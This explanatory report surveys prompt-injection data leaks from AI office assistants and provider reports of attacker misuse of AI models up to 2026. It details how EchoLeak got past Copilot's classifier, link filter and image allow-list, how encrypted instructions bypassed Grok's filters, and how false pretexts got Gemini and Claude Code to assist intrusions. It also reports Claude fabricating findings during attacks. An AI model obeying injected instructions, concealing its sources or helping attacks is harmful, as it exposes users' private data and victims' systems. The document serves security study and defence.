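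*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identified three conditions that together make such a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Larkfield's assistant meets all three, and removing any one would keep the contract inside the company.

| Condition removed | What happens to the attack | What Larkfield loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The brochure never reaches the model | Summaries of mail from customers |
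| Private data | The model asks for the contract and gets nothing | Answers drawn from company files and mail |
| Outward channel | The contract reaches the model but goes no further | Sending mail through the assistant |

Each removal has to be complete. If Larkfield stopped the assistant from sending email, the attacker could still get the contract out through a chat channel shared with a supplier, or inside the web address of an image that the manager's browser fetches. If it blocked access only to the shared drive, the attacker could still ask for other messages in the mailbox. Closing every outward channel would stop the leak but not the injection, so the hidden text could still make the assistant give the manager a false summary. Removing a whole function also makes the assistant much less useful, and later designs try to remove one condition only for the part of a task where it is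 dangerous.

Willison listed 14 products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. This fix works however badly the model is deceived, but the model remains just as easy to deceive, so the next researcher only has to find another channel. Vendors also cannot protect customers who create the three conditions themselves by connecting tools from several makers. Willison dismisses add-on filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in security.

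### Files that were always too widely shared

Larkfield's open payroll folder is a separate problem. If a warehouse worker asks the assistant about salaries and it answers from that folder, it is following permissions that wrongly give the worker access. Nobody has manipulated the assistant, and no data has left the company.

Larkfield has to correct the access rights, preferably before it switches the assistant on, because screening for injected commands or closing the outward channels would not help here. Correcting them can be a lot of work in an organisation that has shared files and messages freely for years. In Slack, a workplace messaging service, every member of a company's workspace can search all its public channels, including those they have never joined. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, observed that staff can't even keep track of the channels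 they belong to. An assistant that searches every public channel can bring up a remark that its author expected only a few colleagues to see.

Over-broad permissions also make injection more damaging, since an attacker who controls the assistant can reach everything the employee can. Correcting the permissions limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. The sales manager needs the harbour contract for her job, so the assistant could still leak it even if her permissions were correct.

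### Slack AI and the question of what counts as a flaw

In August 2024 PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which showed how an attacker could get data out of Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions from a company's Slack messages. In its example, a user had stored an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved the messages containing the key and the instructions. It then followed the instructions and replied with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server.

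All three of Willison's conditions were present, but the attacker also needed the victim to click a link. (EchoLeak, a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no click.) The victim would have had little chance of tracing the leak, because Slack AI's answer cited only the private channel where the key was stored.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August, the same day Slack extended the assistant to uploaded files. That change might have let an outsider plant instructions in a PDF that an employee later uploaded. PromptArmor thought this very likely to work but had not tested it. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". The second point was true but did not address PromptArmor's complaint that anyone who could post in a public channel could give instructions to an assistant with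 access to other people's private messages.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that an attacker with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that the patch fixed the reported problem, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

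Microsoft had already published rules for classifying such reports in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The rules used the term "command injection" and treated the ability to insert text into a prompt as a flaw only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour. Even then, a report was out of scope if only the attacker saw the result, and Microsoft rated it more severely if the result reached or affected other users.

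In a later version of its table, from 2024, Microsoft calls the attack prompt injection and grades it by the damage. Stealing another user's data without any action by that user is "Critical", while an attack that needs a click is "Important". If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue. By these rules, the Slack AI attack would be Important. The Larkfield attack would be Critical because it is a zero-click leak, meaning the victim only has to use the tool normally.

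*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Ten of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully.

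The second reason applies equally to prompt injection, so the difference in treatment must depend mainly on who is harmed. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it affects which flaws get fixed. Under Microsoft's later rules, making an assistant follow instructions in a stranger's email counts only as a content issue unless the researcher can also extract data or make the assistant perform a privileged action.

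## 2024 to spring 2026: What attackers did with AI, according to its providers

Jailbreak experiments show what researchers can get out of a model. Until mid-2026, public evidence of what criminals and spies did with models came largely from the companies that run them. These companies can read their customers' conversations, close accounts and report what they found.

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a Russian military intelligence group asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, and for help with basic scripts, short programs that automate routine work. The North Korean group looked up think tanks and drafted text that was probably for phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to reveal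 a password or open a harmful file. The Iranian group also drafted phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the two Chinese groups mostly used the model like a search engine, and the model refused its requests for code that looked malicious.

Microsoft and OpenAI saw no particularly new techniques and no significant attacks using the models they monitored. But they had searched OpenAI's users for groups that Microsoft already tracked, and this method can't find an attacker whom nobody is tracking yet.

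### What changed between Google's reports

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) similarly examined misuse of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The research covered 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini to research targets and publicly known software flaws, translate text, and write or repair code. Iranian groups used it most. Google found that Gemini made the groups more productive but did not give them new capabilities. It compared the benefit for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit, a long-established toolkit for breaking into systems. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had not seen the groups use AI to discover new vulnerabilities.

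Attackers' attempts to jailbreak Gemini were crude. A few pasted in jailbreak prompts that anyone could find online and added a request for malware, which Gemini refused. One group used this method to request a program that floods a website with traffic, and gave up after a single refusal.

By November 2025 Google thought attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, described malware that queries a language model while running. The Russian group APT28 had used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Malware normally contains its own commands, but PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, an open-weight model, to write commands for gathering documents, then ran them. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The capability gain was small, since an ordinary programmer could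 have written the same commands in advance. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its own code and evade antivirus software, but it was unfinished and could not yet compromise a device.

False pretexts had also begun to work. A China-linked group asked Gemini to help find vulnerabilities on a system the group had broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then said it was playing capture-the-flag, a competition in which people hack systems set up for practice, and Gemini gave it useful advice. The group went on to begin many of its requests with the same pretext. Google pointed out that the questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. An Iranian group posed as a student but pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key. Those details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

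The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) connected Gemini use to later attacks more directly. For example, one group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon sent phishing messages to all of them. Google also investigated Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built criminal AI. Like WormGPT in 2023, it ran on other companies' models, including Gemini. Google still had not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

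In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found a zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login step of a widely used administration tool. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to examine. Its analysts inferred AI use from the exploit's code, which had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, May 2026).

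Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google supports the second claim by arguing that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

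Google also described a suspected China-linked group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The agents chose which scanning tool to run next and checked whether the flaws they found were real. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, much as ordinary users do.

### The data-extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to carry out break-ins. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

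Claude Code reads a file in which users can leave standing instructions. The attacker used this file to claim that the work was network security testing under official support contracts, and to set out attack methods and priorities for choosing targets. Claude could not check whether the victims had agreed to testing.

Claude Code scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to company networks remotely. It collected passwords, disguised a hacking tool so that Windows' built-in antivirus would miss it, and sorted the stolen data. The attacker then threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting the victims' files with ransomware. Claude analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote ransom notes with demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether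 anyone paid.

Accounts differ on how much the attacker contributed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans remained "very much in the loop" in this case. Both statements could be true if Claude carried out every stage under human direction, but the first makes Claude sound far more independent.

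*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as someone "with limited technical skills". Anthropic did not say this in its account of the case, and the detailed methods in the instruction file suggest a skilled attacker.

Anthropic banned the accounts, gave technical details to partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. In mid-September, weeks after publishing the report, it detected a larger campaign that used much the same cover story.

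### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed this second campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

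The operators built software that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Separate instances of Claude did these jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days tracing its extent and banning accounts.

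Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's public summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. For example, they approved the move from scanning to breaking in and decided what data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

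The estimate of 80% to 90% is less precise than it looks. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. It is also unclear whether the human share includes the time spent building the attack software.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though better models could reduce them.

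### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account, and one consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained to CyberScoop that Anthropic had published none and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things". Toby Murray argued in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them.

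Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's account and refused to believe that attackers can get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

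The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The company said it had notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, but it added no public indicators. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) described one intrusion more fully, though other defenders still had nothing specific to search for. Claude had got into a victim's cloud systems through a flaw in a public web server, used stolen keys to move between them, and packed up tens of thousands of internal records.

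The criticism about old techniques is weaker than the one about missing evidence. Anthropic said that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its claim was about how little human labour they needed. If a few people can attack 30 organisations at once, they can do more than before, even when every tool is familiar. The attackers split up the work and lied about its purpose, which partly answers Tentler's question, and Google had seen a similar lie work on Gemini. But only Anthropic could see the records behind its estimate of Claude's share of the work. It is reasonable to accept that the campaign took place and to treat the 80% to 90% as a rough figure from an interested party.

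### Does an attacker's skill predict risk?

The espionage case was the most extreme that Anthropic had seen. To compare it with more typical misuse, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary. This produced 13,873 observations. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection.

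| Activity in which the account used Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, and far fewer used it to find their way around a network they had entered.

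Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. They added these parts, although security teams traditionally multiply them. Multiplication would give a score of zero to an attacker who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

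Technical sophistication was a poor guide to an account's score. The researchers removed it from the total, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 with the remainder, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the number of different techniques an account used was similar, at 0.27. Each measure alone explains less than a tenth of the variation between accounts.

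The espionage group scored the maximum of 100 while using 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and act on its own. ATT&CK has no category for such software. The tactic that best indicated high risk was moving between machines inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

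However, these results concern Anthropic's own score rather than damage to victims. Claude graded the attackers' sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. Investigators may also have given higher impact scores to anyone already inside a network, in which case the scoring method would partly explain that last result. The sample contains only banned accounts with enough detail to map, so the correlations might be stronger among users in general. The study gives Anthropic good reason not to dismiss a suspicious account just because its owner seems unskilled, but it does not show that skilled attackers do no more harm than unskilled ones.

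The same caution applies to the rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers were asking for more help inside live networks, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score also depends partly on what the model can do, so improvements in Claude could have raised it even if attackers made the same requests as before.

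### What a provider cannot see

Anthropic wrote in its espionage report that it could observe only Claude, but that the case probably reflected how attackers used other leading models. That may be right, but Anthropic cannot confirm it from its own records. In February 2026, three months after that report, Google wrote that criminals were advertising autonomous agents but that it had seen no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks.

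In its May edition, Google described groups that registered accounts automatically and sent their requests through relays combining Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Spreading requests this way further limits how much of the operation each provider sees, and banning one account does little to stop it.

When attackers use open-weight models, there may be no provider that can observe the misuse. PROMPTSTEAL reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and investigators learned about it by examining the malware. If APT28 had run Qwen on its own computers, no AI company would have had a record of the requests. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that attackers had stopped misusing AI or that they had switched to models they run themselves.

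Providers also choose what to publish. Microsoft called its five groups a sample, and Guru and colleagues do not say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so nobody can calculate how common any kind of misuse is. Dramatic cases attract attention and advertise both a model's abilities and its maker's vigilance. Anthropic, which sells AI, ended its espionage report by recommending that security teams adopt AI for defence. But a company gains little from inventing a failure of its own safeguards, so Anthropic's admission that Claude helped break into several organisations is more credible than its claim that the campaign was unprecedented. The reports can also understate the problem, because they omit attackers whom providers do not detect.

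Jackson and colleagues complain that AI developers' thresholds for unacceptable cyber risk have little empirical basis. But they open their paper with the two Anthropic cases and do not mention the dispute over the second. Independent evidence has to come from victims, captured malware, or attackers' logs, such as those the security research group Cisco Talos examined later in 2026.

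## 2025 to 2026: Assistants leak company data without a click

The sales manager at Larkfield loses a contract just by asking for a summary of her mail. In early attacks on real office assistants, the victim usually had to do a little more. In February 2024, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

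In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI tools, found a way to get data out of Copilot without the user clicking anything. They reported it to Microsoft and published it in June as EchoLeak.

### How EchoLeak got past Copilot's protections

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal websites, and adds what it finds to the model's input. In Aim's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) says the attack could leak anything in that input, including the earlier conversation.

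The attacker only had to send the employee an email, from any address. The employee then had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but didn't have to open the email. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing one long email with sections on many office topics, which Copilot retrieved for questions on various subjects. Aim published no success rate.

Unlike Larkfield's assistant, Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study based on public information. The data had to leave some other way, and Microsoft had several protections in place. They failed in turn:

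1. A classifier screened incoming text for injected commands. Aim's email never mentioned Copilot or AI and read like instructions to the employee, so the classifier did not flag it.
2. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. At this point the attack worked, but the employee still had to click.
3. Aim replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically. Microsoft had given the browser a list of addresses from which it could load them, and the attacker's server was not on it. But the list included a Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.
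4. Copilot normally names its sources. Aim's email included an instruction not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out, so the employee had no easy way to trace the leak.

Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, but Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. With EchoLeak, the victim no longer had to direct the assistant to the malicious text. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak turned prompt injection from a theoretical risk into a practical one, which somewhat understates what the earlier demonstrations had shown.

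### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told her that five months was "on the (very) high side" for fixing such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Aim had to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, about four months after the report. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

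Microsoft said publicly that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. According to Reddy and Gujral, it began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before Copilot read it. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work.

Those options may explain a contradiction between Aim's two accounts. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. Both statements are true if the setting was introduced with the fix. Larkfield would lose summaries of customers' email if it used the setting.

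Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected, and Aim knew of none that had. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's statement, but there is no reason to doubt it.

Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A year later, Microsoft's score was the lower of the two for SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 while also labelling it critical, and that the database again gave 7.5. A company that prioritised flaws by these scores alone would have set quite different priorities depending on which source it used.

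### Five more leaks

Gruss had warned that other agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, might have the same weakness. Noma Security, another security company, reported a leak in Agentforce the following month, after finding one in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June. In 2026 researchers reported more leaks from Copilot, from Atlassian's assistant Rovo and from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

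| Leak | Entry point | Data in reach | Way out | Fix and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email from anyone | Mail, files, Teams chats, earlier conversation | Image request passed on by a Teams service | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | Public web form for sales enquiries | Customer records | Image address on an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses on 8 September 2025, after 42 days |
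| GeminiJack (Google Gemini Enterprise) | Shared document, email or calendar invitation | Gmail, Calendar, Docs | Image address in the answer | Google had a fix in place by December 2025, about six months after the report at most |
| SearchLeak (Copilot Enterprise Search) | Crafted microsoft.com link that the victim clicks | Mail, login codes, calendar, company files | Automatic transfer with no second click | Microsoft changed its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on 15 June |
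| Rovo (Atlassian) | File that the victim uploads | Jira tickets, Confluence documents, connected services | Web address that Rovo opens | No fix by 5 August 2026, 74 days after the report |
| Grok (xAI) | Web page that the victim asks about | Name, rough location, subscription, prompts in the conversation | Web address that Grok opens | No fix by 19 August 2026, 77 days after the report |

Most of these leaks need no click, but the term "zero-click" covers different situations. An email, a calendar invitation or an enquiry through a sales form reaches the company without the victim doing anything. In the Rovo leak, the victim has to upload the attacker's file, so The Hacker News (2026) objected when PromptArmor, which found the leak, called it zero-click. In the Grok leak, the victim has to choose the attacker's page. SearchLeak needs a click and so isn't zero-click, as Taler (2026) acknowledges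 in the subtitle of *SearchLeak*, a report from the security company Varonis. The difference matters to a company deciding how to protect itself, because training staff to be wary of strange files and links doesn't help with an email they never open.

### Why the same protections kept failing

Several vendors trusted an address because of who owned it, without checking what it could do. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service that would fetch outside content. Noma found that a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses had expired and was for sale, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Anyone who bought it would have had an approved destination for stolen data. Salesforce took the domain back and began enforcing its trusted list for Agentforce. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* gives the dates. SearchLeak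 exploited the same kind of trust at the start of the attack. Its link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that look for phishing links were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web.

A list of approved image addresses also can't prevent a leak if the assistant can open web pages itself. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack sent data out by loading an image. Rovo and Grok could put the data into a web address and open it themselves, so the victim's browser had nothing to block. This kind of leak is also harder for a company to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that in ShadowLeak, an earlier and similar leak from ChatGPT, the request came from OpenAI's side, so it might never appear in the customer's own monitoring. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

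Atlassian lets an organisation turn off web search in Rovo, but this didn't stop Rovo from leaking data. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that the setting removed the search but left the tool for opening search results, which Rovo could still use to open an address it had composed itself. The user saw only sensible suggestions for organising their tickets. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later and, by its account, heard nothing more despite repeated follow-ups.

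Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans, according to The Hacker News. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira-family apps, Rovo's chat stays available until they block it for every one of those apps.

The Grok attack got around filters differently, by encrypting the instructions on the attacker's page so that they would look like meaningless characters to a filter. Grok then ran code to decrypt the instructions and followed them. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) argues that the model treated the output of its own code as more trustworthy than text from a web page. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a filter can't detect harm in a message it can't decode, and here Grok could run code while the filter could not. According to Cyber Security News, the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, and the failures came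 from decryption mistakes rather than safeguards.

Grok's case is less serious for a company than the others because the demonstration took a user's conversation and account details, not company files. But people paste company material into chatbots, as Samsung found, and Adversa AI expects the same technique to be more dangerous in agents that hold passwords or can change software.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

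Researchers carried out all six attacks as demonstrations, and none has a publicly known victim. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Let's Data Science's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* says the same of SearchLeak. In *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), the OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed GeminiJack as a hazard, its category for plausible harm that has not occurred. Cyber Security News found no reports of abuse for Grok. The two published reports on Rovo contain no evidence of real attacks either, though, as The Hacker News notes, this doesn't show that none took place.

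This is less reassuring than it would be after an ordinary break-in. The user may see nothing unusual afterwards, and if the request leaves from the vendor's servers, only the vendor may have a record of it.

Google looked for real attacks on the public web, which is easier to observe than private mailboxes. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known forms of prompt injection, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to SecurityWeek, they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, attempts to influence search rankings, helpful guidance for AI tools, and some malicious attacks.

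Malicious prompt injections on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, which quotes Google at length. This relative increase doesn't measure how common such pages are, how many assistants obeyed them, or how many companies lost data. Some of the commands would have deleted all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work. It mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and they were not using the advanced methods that researchers had published.

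Google's method probably undercounts skilled attackers. A search for known patterns could easily miss text like Aim's email, which got past Microsoft's classifier because it looked like an ordinary work email. The archive also contains no private email, shared documents or calendar invitations, which EchoLeak and GeminiJack used as entry points.

The security company Forcepoint reported on injections in the wild at about the same time. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had shown attackers using the technique against AI systems in production and stealing data and passwords. He is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, which sells controls on data access. Google's findings don't support his conclusion. They show that people are planting a growing number of malicious instructions, mostly crude ones, but include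 no evidence of a successful theft.

### Bugs or a flaw in the design

Gruss told Goldman that EchoLeak was a symptom of how agents process trusted and untrusted text together, a point David C later made too. He compared this to the design flaws of 1990s software, which led to decades of attacks. He thought Microsoft had tried to stop EchoLeak at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface so large. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) made a similar argument and compared vendors to a road engineer who puts a barrier on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

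Vendors mostly treat each report as a flaw to fix, and there is a good case for this. EchoLeak needed several separate faults to work, so repairing one could stop the attack. A fix on the vendor's servers protects every customer at once, while companies can take months to install an ordinary update. Salesforce had let a domain expire through an oversight, and buying it back fully solved that part of the problem.

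The vendors do more than repair individual faults. Microsoft promised more layers of defence after EchoLeak. Google's Gemini Enterprise includes a screening service that blocks suspected injections by default, according to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, although the index found no outside testing of the product. Defences can also improve between reports. Adversa AI used the encryption trick to jailbreak the public version of Gemini, but the trick's success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026. Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

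Ravia takes a position between the two. He compares EchoLeak to the stack overflow, a memory error that programmers learned to contain with one general defence once they had identified it as a distinct problem. He wants a similar defence against what Aim calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Aim sells such a defence, and the companies that found the other five leaks also sell security. They therefore have a reason to stress that the problem is general and that customers need protection beyond what the vendor provides, although the leaks they demonstrated are real.

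The dispute is easier to settle for some entry points than for others. Varonis found a second way into Rovo, through a link that loaded the attacker's instructions into the chat when a user clicked it. Atlassian fixed this on 8 July 2026, and the researcher who reported it confirmed the fix. Rovo doesn't need to accept instructions from strangers' links, so this was an ordinary bug. PromptArmor's attack placed its instructions in a document. An assistant that can't read documents is of little use, so Atlassian can't remove this entry point, though it can block the route by which data leaves.

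Copilot's record supports the design argument. Researchers have publicly shown at least four ways of getting data out of it since 2024. The latest came in August 2026, when Microsoft patched a flaw that Varonis had found, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft fixed all four, but each fix left room for another route. The number of discoveries partly reflects how many people now look for such flaws in a prominent product. Still, if these were isolated mistakes, one would expect a company with Microsoft's resources to have fewer of them left by now.

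Freestone's remedy is to control access at the data itself. This would limit the damage, as would correcting the file permissions at Larkfield, but neither would have stopped EchoLeak or the Rovo leak. A defence against such leaks has to check where an instruction came from and where the data is going, as well as who is asking.

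## 2025 to 2026: Designs that limit what a deceived assistant can do

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once attackers adapted to them. Such defences try to make a model harder to deceive, or to detect the deception. Builders can instead assume that someone will deceive the model, and limit what it can do afterwards. David C recommended this in December 2025, and Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls it current best practice.

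Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn the advice into a strict rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so their designs restrict what the agent can do.

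### A planner that never reads the mail

The idea of limiting what a deceived assistant can do predates the failed defences. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees outside text, which is handled by a quarantined model with no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a placeholder name, so the privileged model can have a summary displayed on the screen without reading it.

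This protects the choice of actions but not their details. Suppose Larkfield's sales manager asks the assistant to send the harbour contract to an engineer whose address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has hidden a command in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the contract there.

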